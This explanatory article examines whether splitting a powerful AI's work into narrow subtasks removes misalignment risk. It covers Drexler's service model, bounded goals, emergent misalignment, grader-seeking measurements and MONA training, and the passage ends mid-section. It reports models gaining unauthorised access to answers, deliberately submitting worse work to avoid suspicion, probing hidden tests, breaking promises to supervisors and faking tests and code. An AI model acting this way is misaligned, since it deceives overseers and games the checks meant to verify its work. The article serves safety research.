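# Does splitting a powerful AI's work into narrow subtasks remove the main misalignment risks?

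## What it means to split an AI's work, and which risks this is meant to remove

Task decomposition is a proposal for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems without giving any one of them a broad goal. Someone divides a large job into pieces, gives each piece to a separate run of an AI system, limits what that run may use, know and affect, and then combines the results. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of such limited systems could do everything people hoped for from a single general-purpose AI, without necessarily bringing the dangers they feared from one.

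### One job, done two ways

Suppose a city wants a bridge and gives the whole job to one AI agent, a system that makes plans and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, telling it to provide the best crossing it can. In the picture of AI that Drexler was arguing against, the agent turns this request into a preference over states of the world, then looks for whatever actions would bring about the state it prefers. Those actions include drawing up plans, but also persuading the council to increase the budget, getting more computers for simulations, and preventing anyone from switching the agent off before the bridge is built.

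Drexler's alternative is a chain of smaller jobs. For a bridge it would run roughly like this:

1. A conversational system talks with the city's engineers, takes in their words, sketches and references to earlier bridges, and produces an informal description of what they want.
2. Another system turns the description into a technical specification: the span, the loads, the clearance for ships, the ceiling on cost. It goes back to the engineers wherever the description leaves something open.
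3. A generator proposes candidate designs, and a simulator scores each one against the specification. This loop runs many times, and good designs go into a library for later jobs.
4. Screening systems compare the survivors with rival designs and look for faults.
5. People pick one, or none.

None of these parts has the job of getting a bridge built. The simulator is finished once it returns a score. Drexler points out that human engineers already organise design this way, and that a single agent would have to go through the same steps internally: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." On this view, the chain is no more complicated than the agent, but people can see the connections between its steps.

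Drexler also acknowledges that the chain as a whole has the abilities that worry people about a superintelligent agent. It models the outside world, makes plans and talks to humans. His proposal assumes that these abilities are much less dangerous when no part combines them with a goal in the outside world.

Each AI step in the list is a subtask, or a small bundle of them. A subtask is a piece of a larger job given to one run of an AI system, with its own instructions, inputs and expected output. Its scope is the set of limits on how long it runs and what it may use, know and affect. The simulator's scope might be ten minutes of computing, one specification, one design file, no internet connection, and permission to return a number. Decomposition means both dividing the job and combining the outputs into a finished result. The coordinator is the person or AI system that divides the job, assigns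 the subtasks and combines the outputs. Drexler uses the term "AI service" for a system that does one bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Some of these services only coordinate others.

CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses the more everyday example of summarising a book. The work can be split by chapter, or if necessary by page or paragraph, and the summaries then combined. The text requires subtasks to be independent, so that someone can summarise one paragraph without knowing the rest, and the results to fit together coherently. The bridge example only partly meets this standard. Simulations can run side by side, but nobody can test a design before it exists, and a failed test may mean returning to the specification. The book example doesn't fully meet it either, since the last chapter of a novel can change the meaning of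 the first.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" causes confusion in this debate because it can describe a task, a body of knowledge or a goal. Machine translation, for example, is a narrow task that can require broad knowledge.

Translation is about as narrow as a task can be. Drexler describes a translation system as a function from one string of characters to another, and the episode ends once the text is translated. But translating well can require broad knowledge. A chemistry textbook takes some chemistry, and a novel takes history, idiom and a sense of why people do things. Google's translation network, in the version Drexler discusses, learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. Researchers found that a multilingual version represented sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever their language, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning beyond matching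 words. Drexler's 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes the extreme case of a superintelligent translator that knows everything about the world and human beings but still only translates text.

So a narrow task does not require narrow knowledge, and it does not guarantee a narrow goal either. A trained system's learned goal is what it actually pursues, which can differ from the task its developers trained it on. Developers train a translator with examples and a scoring method rather than a formal definition of translation, and the network learns whatever behaviour scored well. If they score it by how much readers like the result, it might learn to please readers, and soften an insult in a diplomatic letter that the recipient badly needed to understand. A more fanciful example is a translator that slants thousands of documents to nudge events in some direction. Both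 systems still take in text and put out text, so nobody could tell which one they had by looking at the task alone.

Drexler thinks the fanciful case is very unlikely, because training for quality and efficiency should eliminate any activity that does not help with the task. This claim about what training produces needs its own evidence, because it does not follow from how the task is defined.

### The failures in question

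An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers or users did not intend. Drexler quotes an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the land with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people to experiment on. The system could do these things without malice, because its goal has no upper limit and its instruction leaves out most of what people care about.

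The example involves theft because resources, influence and continued operation help with almost any open-ended goal, such as curing cancer or winning at chess forever. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. They are instrumental because they serve some further end, and convergent because systems with very different ends would all have reason to seek them. Much of the classic worry about powerful AI rests on this point, since it means people could not make a system safe just by choosing a harmless-sounding goal for it.

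Reward hacking is a more ordinary failure, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a developer who wants to benefit society in the long run but cannot measure that, and so trains a system on users' reported satisfaction instead. If the training optimizes for satisfaction hard enough, the system may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

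Splitting the work should help more against resource grabs than against reward hacking. Grabbing resources makes most sense for a system with a big, long-running goal, so removing that goal ought to help a great deal. Reward hacking doesn't require such a goal. Even within a narrow subtask, the bridge generator could find a design that scores very well because of a bug in the simulator. A smaller goal does little to prevent this, so someone has to notice it.

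### Why smaller pieces should be safer

Supporters expect decomposition to lower risk by giving each system less motive and less opportunity to misbehave, and by making its work easier to check.

The argument from motive is the most ambitious. Rohin Shah writes, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, that a service working on a bounded task will not run a long-term planning process, so it will lack the usual convergent instrumental goals, except where these help with the task before its time is up. A system with an hour to finish a calculation can therefore still use more computers during that hour, but it has no use for political influence next year, because on Drexler's account effects that far away add nothing to its score. This argument assumes that the learned goal is as bounded as the task, which the translation example leaves open.

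Opportunity depends less on what goes on inside the system. Whatever goal the simulator has learned, it cannot lobby the council if its only output is a number passed to another program. Drexler adds that a part cannot act on information it never received, in training or in use, or pass that information to other parts, however cleverly they encode their messages. Inference can fill in only some of what is missing. Drexler's example is that nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Limiting memory has a similar effect. If developers run a fixed copy of a system afresh for each subtask, it cannot build up a plan across subtasks unless something it wrote earlier comes back to it as input.

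This argument has weakened somewhat since 2019, because a modern language model has already read an enormous range of text before a developer gives it a subtask. The developer can withhold particulars, such as who the client is and what the other parts are doing, but the model already has general knowledge of councils, computers and persuasion. For a job like translation, people want it to have that knowledge. The developer still fully controls what the model can act on.

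Splitting the work also makes it easier to check. When a single agent does everything, people see only the request and the finished bridge design, but a chain of subtasks lets them read the specification before any system generates a design, rerun a simulation on different software, and have a separate system look for flaws in the result. CeSIA adds that people can judge a small task more easily than a large one, which also makes it easier to train systems to do it well. Drexler accepts that the insides of neural networks may stay unreadable and proposes monitoring the communication between them instead. For example, a system that organises food production can call on cooking and delivery services without causing concern, but a call to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins should raise an alarm, even if no one can tell what the system was computing.

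Checking is the only one of the three that does much about reward hacking, and it has an obvious gap. Approving every part of a bridge doesn't establish that the finished bridge will stand, and a reviewer who sees only one bolt is poorly placed to judge that.

These arguments can fail separately, which helps the proposal. If training produces a system with a strange and far-reaching goal, its access is still tightly limited and a reviewer still sees its output. The limits that protect people from the simulator apply least to the coordinator, because it may need to see the brief, the designs and the scores, and to direct the other parts.

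### What splitting leaves alone

Splitting an AI's work into narrow subtasks was not meant to prevent deliberate misuse. A chain of well-behaved services will design a weapon if the person directing it asks for one and no service refuses. Drexler devotes a chapter of the report to the dangers that remain, and warns there that AI services could strengthen people who intend harm. In the 2018 talk, Drexler worried more about whether a company's aims were good than about whether its AI shared its owners' aims. Shah likewise reads the case for services as an argument about accidents rather than misuse.

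People who wrote about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, had made the same concession. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges that owners could use an oracle for selfish or destructive ends. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern notes that this is true even if the oracle itself is safe and securely contained.

Decomposition also doesn't stop anyone from building a single powerful agent. Drexler says that advanced services would make this easier, and he expects people to do it unless others actively prevent them. Harm can also occur without malice or a rogue system, because people may ask for things that are bad for them and competing developers may supply them. Replying to Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai complained that Drexler's report gave such human failings three short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages, and treated them as a matter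 of what people choose to do with AI. Dai wanted designers to take responsibility for the combined risk from people and machines. That seems a fair complaint about the report, but it is a weaker objection to decomposition, which could be worth having even if it dealt only with accidents.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of an older argument about whether advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that it does not, and offered Google Maps as a model. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, whereas an agent would also drive it. Karnofsky called programs like Google Maps tools, and thought developers could nearly always choose to have an AI display its answer rather than act on it.

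Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses tools alongside oracles, "genies" that carry out one command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns" that act on their own. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought an oracle could be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer questions. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16* quotes the book's definition of a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", which doesn't rule out a system that exhibits such behaviour anyway.

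Tool and oracle designs limit what a system does with its answer, but one system still does all the work of finding it. Christiano and colleagues divided that work too, in a training method they called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so the next round starts with better helpers. The purpose was to train AI on work that no human could judge unaided, such as setting economic policy, although the experiments used five toy problems and a hand-written program in place of the person. Developers discard the division into subquestions once training ends. The finished model works alone and may solve the problem in a quite different way, so any safety that came from separating the parts is lost. Iterated amplification and the research programme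 known as factored cognition share a central assumption, that hard thinking can be divided into easy pieces.

Drexler's report kept the components separate while the system was working, and made that separation the purpose of the design. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* later restated the model for large language models, which are far more general than the specialised services of 2019. By 2026 developers routinely run such models as agents, alone or in large teams in which one agent hands out work to others. Teams are useful for reasons unrelated to safety, since they can work in parallel and take on jobs too long for a single run. But a team can divide its work into subtasks while placing hardly any limits on its members, who might all have the same broad knowledge, internet access and shared files.

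## Whether a system given a narrow task has only a narrow goal

The argument from motive works only if a system's goal is as small as its task. Drexler defends that idea across several chapters of the 2019 report, and the defence comes down to three claims:

1. A system of any level of intelligence can have a bounded goal, one that covers a limited job and ends at a definite time.
2. A system with a bounded goal gains little or nothing by seeking power.
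3. If developers optimise a system hard for a bounded task, and count its use of resources and its side effects as costs, they will tend to remove abilities and plans that the task doesn't need.

The claim that bounded goals are possible is hard to dispute. The claim about power holds only under conditions that people often omit when they repeat it. The claim about optimisation fits the translation networks of 2019 better than the general-purpose language models that now do most subtasks.

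### A large intelligence with a small goal

Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine could care about something worthless. Drexler uses it to argue that such a machine could also have a narrow goal, such as translating one sentence and then stopping.

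A rational AI can have a narrow goal, despite an objection from decision theory that any sufficiently rational AI will end up steering the whole future towards its favourite outcome. The objection relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions must act as if it gave every possible outcome a number, its utility, and chose whatever had the highest expected utility. The theorem puts almost no limit on what the utilities are about. Drexler points out that the conditions are met by an agent that never acts, by one that values all outcomes equally, and by one that acts only once, because a single choice cannot conflict with any other. An AI translator could also meet them and have no preference about anything that happens after it finishes translating.

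Much of a system's intelligence can also be in components that make no decisions. Drexler lists models that predict the next state of the world from the present one, or predict how people would judge an outcome. A car could use superintelligent versions of these models to steer while its only goal was to reach the passenger's destination.

This argument shows only that a superintelligent translator could have either a very narrow goal or a very broad one. It doesn't help a developer predict which of the two a training run will produce.

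### A million paperclips

Drexler gives Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals as staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Drexler notes that Bostrom applied the list only to agents whose final goals concern the future. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so survival and extra resources would not have helped it.

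But a narrow task can still be unbounded. Drexler credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with an example from around 1990. A machine asked to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery, because "best possible" sets no upper limit on how well it should play.

Asking for a definite amount isn't enough to limit what an agent does, as Bostrom showed with an agent that has to make a fixed number of paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. After making and counting them, it is 99.9% sure that it has finished, so its expected utility is 0.999. A more careful recount would make it 99.99% sure, raising its expected utility by 0.0009. Nothing else affects its utility, so it recounts even for this small gain. Cutting its remaining doubt tenfold again would add 0.00009, and the next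 tenfold cut would add 0.000009. The gains never reach zero, because a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain. The agent could go on to build better scales, then laboratories to test the scales, then defences against theft of the paperclips.

Now suppose each recount costs the agent 0.0001, in the same units as its utility.

| Recount | Certainty afterwards | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
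| First | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Second | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00001 |
| Third | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | −0.000091 |

The agent recounts once and stops. Its task is exactly as narrow as before, so the cost made the difference.

The penalty doesn't have to be large. Once the agent is 99.9% sure of its count, all the recounts it might ever make could add only a thousandth of the job's value. Any plan with a larger penalty than that is a bad plan by the agent's own goal, and laboratories and armed guards would carry a larger penalty on any reasonable scale.

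But the penalty for using resources has to cover everything the agent might use. If it covers only the agent's own electricity, the agent can recount on other people's computers without penalty. Replacing the penalty with a ceiling ("stop at 99.9%") removes the agent's reason to continue past the ceiling, but gives it no reason to prefer a modest way of getting there over an extravagant one.

This refutes the simpler argument that a task is safe because it is narrow, but it doesn't refute Drexler's. His AI services also have limited resources and time, and he asked for penalties for side effects.

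### What pays off before the deadline

A deadline is a cruder limit than a penalty. It doesn't rule out gaining power that helps before time runs out, which is the exception in Shah's summary. The size of that exception depends on how quickly the power becomes useful.

A system with sixty minutes to run as many bridge simulations as it can, at one a minute, will complete 60 on one computer. If it spends the first ten minutes getting a second computer, it can run both for the remaining fifty and complete 100. If getting the second computer takes forty minutes, it completes only 40, fewer than if it had used just one. A deadline therefore rules out forms of power that take too long to acquire, but not quick ones such as a borrowed password, extra computing or a look at the answer key. More forms of power become worth acquiring as systems work faster and as developers give them longer jobs.

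*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several cases of recent models cheating on their tasks. Anthropic described a version of its Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests. A goal that ended with the task would be enough to explain either case, yet the cases include unauthorised access and concealment, which are much of what people feared from systems with unlimited goals. Limiting a system's goal seems to restrict the extent of this behaviour more than the kind.

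Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments under Shah's summary. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service runs briefly, returns a plan and has no further goals. Dai asked why being bounded would stop the service from producing a plan that deceives anyone who might interfere, or one that causes human extinction. Shah conceded the point and replied that the instrumental goals had moved "one level up", out of the planner and into the plan. Shah expected them to be easier to deal with there, partly because people can read a plan and partly because they can ask for one based on a sensible reading of their request instead of a literal one. Shah admitted having no real explanation for why this felt like an easier problem.

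A plan does nothing until someone carries it out, and that is surely part of the answer. It makes a service that only writes plans a real improvement on an agent that also acts on them. Dai's scenario removes this safeguard by assuming that someone in a hurry cuts out the human reader and has the service write plans for machines to execute directly. But Dai did find a gap in Drexler's argument. Drexler's point that remote effects add nothing to a bounded system's score is true of a simulator, but it can't be true of a service whose plans developers score by how many patients survive over the next ten years. The objective of such a service extends ten years ahead, however quickly the service finishes, and shortening the objective to match the running time would make the service useless for planning a cure.

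### What optimising for a task removes

Drexler's third claim is that optimising harder makes a system safer when the task is bounded and the objective penalises the right things. This is the most original of the three claims, because writers on AI risk had treated strong optimisation as the source of the danger.

The argument is by analogy with vehicles. A car optimised for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. In the same way, an efficient route planner will not translate text, because that ability would take up capacity without improving its routes. Scheming also takes computation, since a system that works out how to manipulate a city council has to model the council and search through plans. If developers penalise computation heavily enough, training should favour systems that don't scheme. Developers can choose the size of the penalty to shape the system, whatever the real price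 of electricity.

Side effects are harder to penalize, because someone has to specify which ones matter. Drexler suggests training separate models to predict what people would approve or disapprove of, using the large written record of human actions and people's opinions about them. Those models could then help set penalties for the effects people care about. Drexler admits that the criteria for approval might be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, so this approach works best when the task is already fairly contained.

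The economics now favour general models over narrow systems. Training a general language model is very expensive, but a developer does it once and then uses the model for millions of different jobs. Abilities that a job doesn't need then add almost nothing to its cost, while training a separate system for each subtask is now more expensive. Shah had doubted the economic case for narrow systems in 2019, because systems trained as a whole had kept beating systems that people assembled from parts. A developer who wants a bridge simulation checked in 2026 will probably send it to a model that can also translate, write software and argue a case. Developers can still charge for computing during each run, which limits how long the model works on the subtask but doesn't reduce its abilities.

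The argument has another gap, because the cost in the paperclip example was part of the agent's own goal, while Drexler's costs are part of the score that developers use in training. The paperclip reasoning applies to a trained system only if training gives it a goal that includes those costs. Training might instead give it something else, such as a habit of looking economical whenever someone measures its costs. Whether training passes on the goal that developers scored is a factual question, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

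### Narrow training with broad effects

Højmark and colleagues recall two well-known cases in which a trained system learned the wrong goal. In one, researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, to teach an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In the other, a system for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. In both cases, the wrong goal was about as narrow as the right one.

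Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should rule over humans and gave advice likely to hurt the person asking. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers.

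In one variation, the researchers kept the insecure code in the training examples but had the user ask for it for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The likelier explanation is that the model had learned something about the sort of assistant that would slip insecure code to an unsuspecting user, since learning to write the code was evidently not the cause. In another variation, the assistant in the examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have seen nothing wrong.

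Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found the same kind of spread in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in very small models with half a billion parameters. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which training on open reward hacking also made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. Developers can reduce that spread with "inoculation prompting", which means asking for the hack during training so that the model doesn't learn it as something its developers didn't want. However, Højmark and colleagues also cite 2026 research showing that the trained model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

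These experiments undermine the assumption that training on narrow material changes only narrow behaviour. A general model seems to use some of the same traits everywhere, so adjusting one of them for a small task can change it for every other task. The experiments don't show that narrow training in general makes models malicious, because they all trained models on bad behaviour. A model fine-tuned on honest bridge calculations has no obvious reason to start recommending that machines rule over people.

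### Models that side with their grader

Using deliberately bad examples is an artificial way to get a bad result. In a more ordinary case, a system might learn to care about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, instead of what the grader was supposed to measure.

Drexler devoted a chapter to arguing that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking agents. On his account, a reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system, and the system neither receives it nor wants it. This describes the algorithm correctly, but a capable language model has a good deal of information about how developers train language models, and it could learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim at that. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, set out to measure how much this happens.

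The difficulty is that a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. So the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They took two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents given to one copy implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy got the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and subtracted one rate from the other:

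gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users like them and the grader doesn't)

If, for example, the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The team had to set the two parties against each other because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. As a check, the team trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time.

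They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over an invented European law as training progressed. Its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

Preferences about Python style are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its task. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

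| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% may be more informative than the 87%. The late version broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it had read any of the documents. It became honest when it learned that honesty would score well, so a developer who gave it a recognizable honesty test could get a very reassuring result.

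Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, and the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the gap changed far less in a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5.

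This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce grader-seeking in a leading model, and weaker evidence that it generally does. The o3 versions had no safety training, nearly all the tasks were coding, and the researchers acknowledge that an unnoticed slant in the documents could have favoured one party. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's project for a training course, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence against assuming that the effect is general.

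Drexler's argument depends on how far ahead a grader-seeking model looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, meaning the single run being scored. If so, Drexler was half right, because the learned goal differs from the task but ends when the task does. A bridge simulator with this goal might exploit a bug to get a better score, but it would have no interest in next year's council elections. However, a model could also please its grader for the sake of something more distant, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both kinds of model, so their numbers can't show whether o3's learned goal was bounded.

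A system given a narrow task may not have much of a goal at all. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes what current systems routinely do to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code and playing down problems in their work, and calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". It classes this behaviour as "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation, and says even these motives could lead to humans losing control.

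When work is split into subtasks, a model like this would aim to pass the check on each one. That could work well where the check reliably catches errors, but it is a poor arrangement where incorrect work can pass.

### Whether narrower training would help

If varied training gives models general motives, training them on a narrower range of tasks might prevent that. Drexler had roughly this in mind in 2019, and some recent theory supports it. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

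A made-up example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded up to 10,000 times, as often as the general habit of working out what the grader wants. If the episodes are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick has only ten chances to be rewarded, while the general habit still has 10,000. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also accounts for how common reward-seeking reasoning is at the start. Even when it is very rare, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate takes about the same multiple of extra variety to overcome (the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales). Real training runs may not behave like the toy model. *Toward a Science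 of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research and three other organisations, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which researchers can use to test such arguments quantitatively.

If the hypothesis is right, narrow training should produce fewer systems that reason about graders in general. It won't stop systems from learning local tricks, and may well encourage them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small training environments, each with a built-in loophole such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to evaluate itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes although nobody had told them to. Local tricks are still less of a problem than general reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests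 as ones to skip, without ever reasoning about rewards. An engineer can search for that marker, and the trick doesn't help the model outside programming.

"Narrow training" can mean training a system on one kind of task from the beginning, as with the translators of 2019, or fine-tuning a general model on one kind of task. The hypothesis is much more reassuring about the translators than about fine-tuned models, because a general model starts with whatever it has already learned about graders, and the emergent misalignment experiments show that narrow fine-tuning can change its behaviour well beyond that task. Most subtasks in 2026 don't even involve fine-tuning. A developer gives a general model narrow instructions and leaves its training unchanged, so any general motive the model learned is still there when it opens the bridge file.

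Going back to separately trained systems would mean giving up the broad knowledge that makes the general model good at the work. To avoid this, Drexler suggested using a broad and possibly untrustworthy system to help develop compact ones that keep particular skills but lack the information and goals that would make them dangerous. Drexler thought extracting a skill from a trained system could be easier than teaching it from experience alone. The compact system would be as narrow as its task if it picked up the large model's engineering skill but not its interest in the grader. Training it to copy the large model's outputs doesn't guarantee that it will pick up only the skill.

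## Training a system on one step at a time

Developers can limit how training rewards a model without restricting its broad knowledge. They divide a long job into steps, score each step separately, and never use a later reward to reinforce an earlier action. This makes each step a subtask in training as well as in use.

Training a system on one step at a time is meant to prevent a kind of cheating that spans several steps. Suppose one system writes the specification for a bridge and then designs the bridge, and developers score the design by how well it meets the specification. The system can score very well by writing an undemanding specification. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with either half, since the specification contains no errors and the design satisfies it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning an undesired strategy that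 scores well only because at least two steps work together. Their remedy, developed at Google DeepMind, is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). A myopic system gives no weight to results beyond its current step.

### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that each action leads to as much total reward as possible from that point on. At step i of a job, it pushes the system to maximise

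E[ r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T) ]

Here r(i) is the reward for step i, and T is the last step. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future. E means the average over the ways the rest of the job might go.

If developers reward only the finished result, every step's reward except the last, r(T), is zero. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* calls this outcome supervision and contrasts it with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning. The research organisation Ought had argued for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. But scoring every step doesn't by itself stop an early step from earning credit for what it makes possible later, because the system can still be trained on the sum of the step rewards. David Lindner, one of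 the MONA researchers, told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that people who use process supervision today typically do train on that sum.

MONA removes the sum. At step i it maximises only

I(i) + A(i)

I(i) is the immediate reward for what the step achieves at once, which for an intermediate step is often nothing. A(i) is the approval, a judge's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The judge can be a person, a model trained to predict people's judgments, or a language model with instructions. Without A(i), the system would learn to pursue only immediate reward. Approval lets it also learn to take steps that help much later, provided the judge can see why they would.

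*MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, points out that developers already train chatbots in much this way. People rate single replies, and the chatbot learns to give replies they rate highly. Developers use long-range rewards when they train agents on tasks with many steps.

### Writing weak tests and then passing them

Farquhar and colleagues used programming exercises to build a two-step version of the bridge problem. An agent reads a problem and writes ten tests for a solution. A language model judges whether the tests are valid and correct, but isn't told to check that they cover the problem. The agent then writes code, and its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The tests count for a tenth as much as the code.

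The table below applies those rules to invented scores. Suppose the judge scores thorough tests at 0.9 and weak tests at 0.7. A real solution takes 200 characters and passes every test. A fake solution takes 50 characters and passes all the weak tests but only one of the ten thorough ones.

| Tests | Code | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Real | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
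| Thorough | Fake | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Weak | Real | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Weak | Fake | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Ordinary training (with no discount) compares total reward across the steps, so it reinforces writing weak tests and then fake code. A stricter judge would not change this, because even if weak tests scored nothing, the cheating strategy would earn 0.90 against 0.69 for honest work.

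Under MONA, the choice of tests depends only on the reward for that step, which is 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.07 for weak ones, so training favours thorough tests. The agent then writes code against those tests, and real code earns 0.60 while fake code earns nothing. It ends up with a working program and a total reward of 0.69, less than cheating would have earned. The protection comes entirely from the first step, because if the agent did happen to write weak tests, MONA would still reward it for faking the code.

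The judge can discourage the plot without recognising it, as long as it scores weak tests slightly lower than comprehensive ones. Filan asked what would happen if it scored both kinds equally, and Lindner conceded that training would then favour neither, so the outcome would depend on the model's existing habits. Lindner thought the judge had in practice favoured more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran the experiment with a judge that rewarded correctness alone, so the result depends partly on a preference that wasn't in the judge's instructions.

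In the experiment, the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, that it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and then trained it. By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had found the cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but their code did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both kinds of agent tried the cheat at some point, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

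### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

The second environment concerns concealment. The agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on that summary. A second model reads the summary and penalises any reference to nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality, Welsh or English, always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

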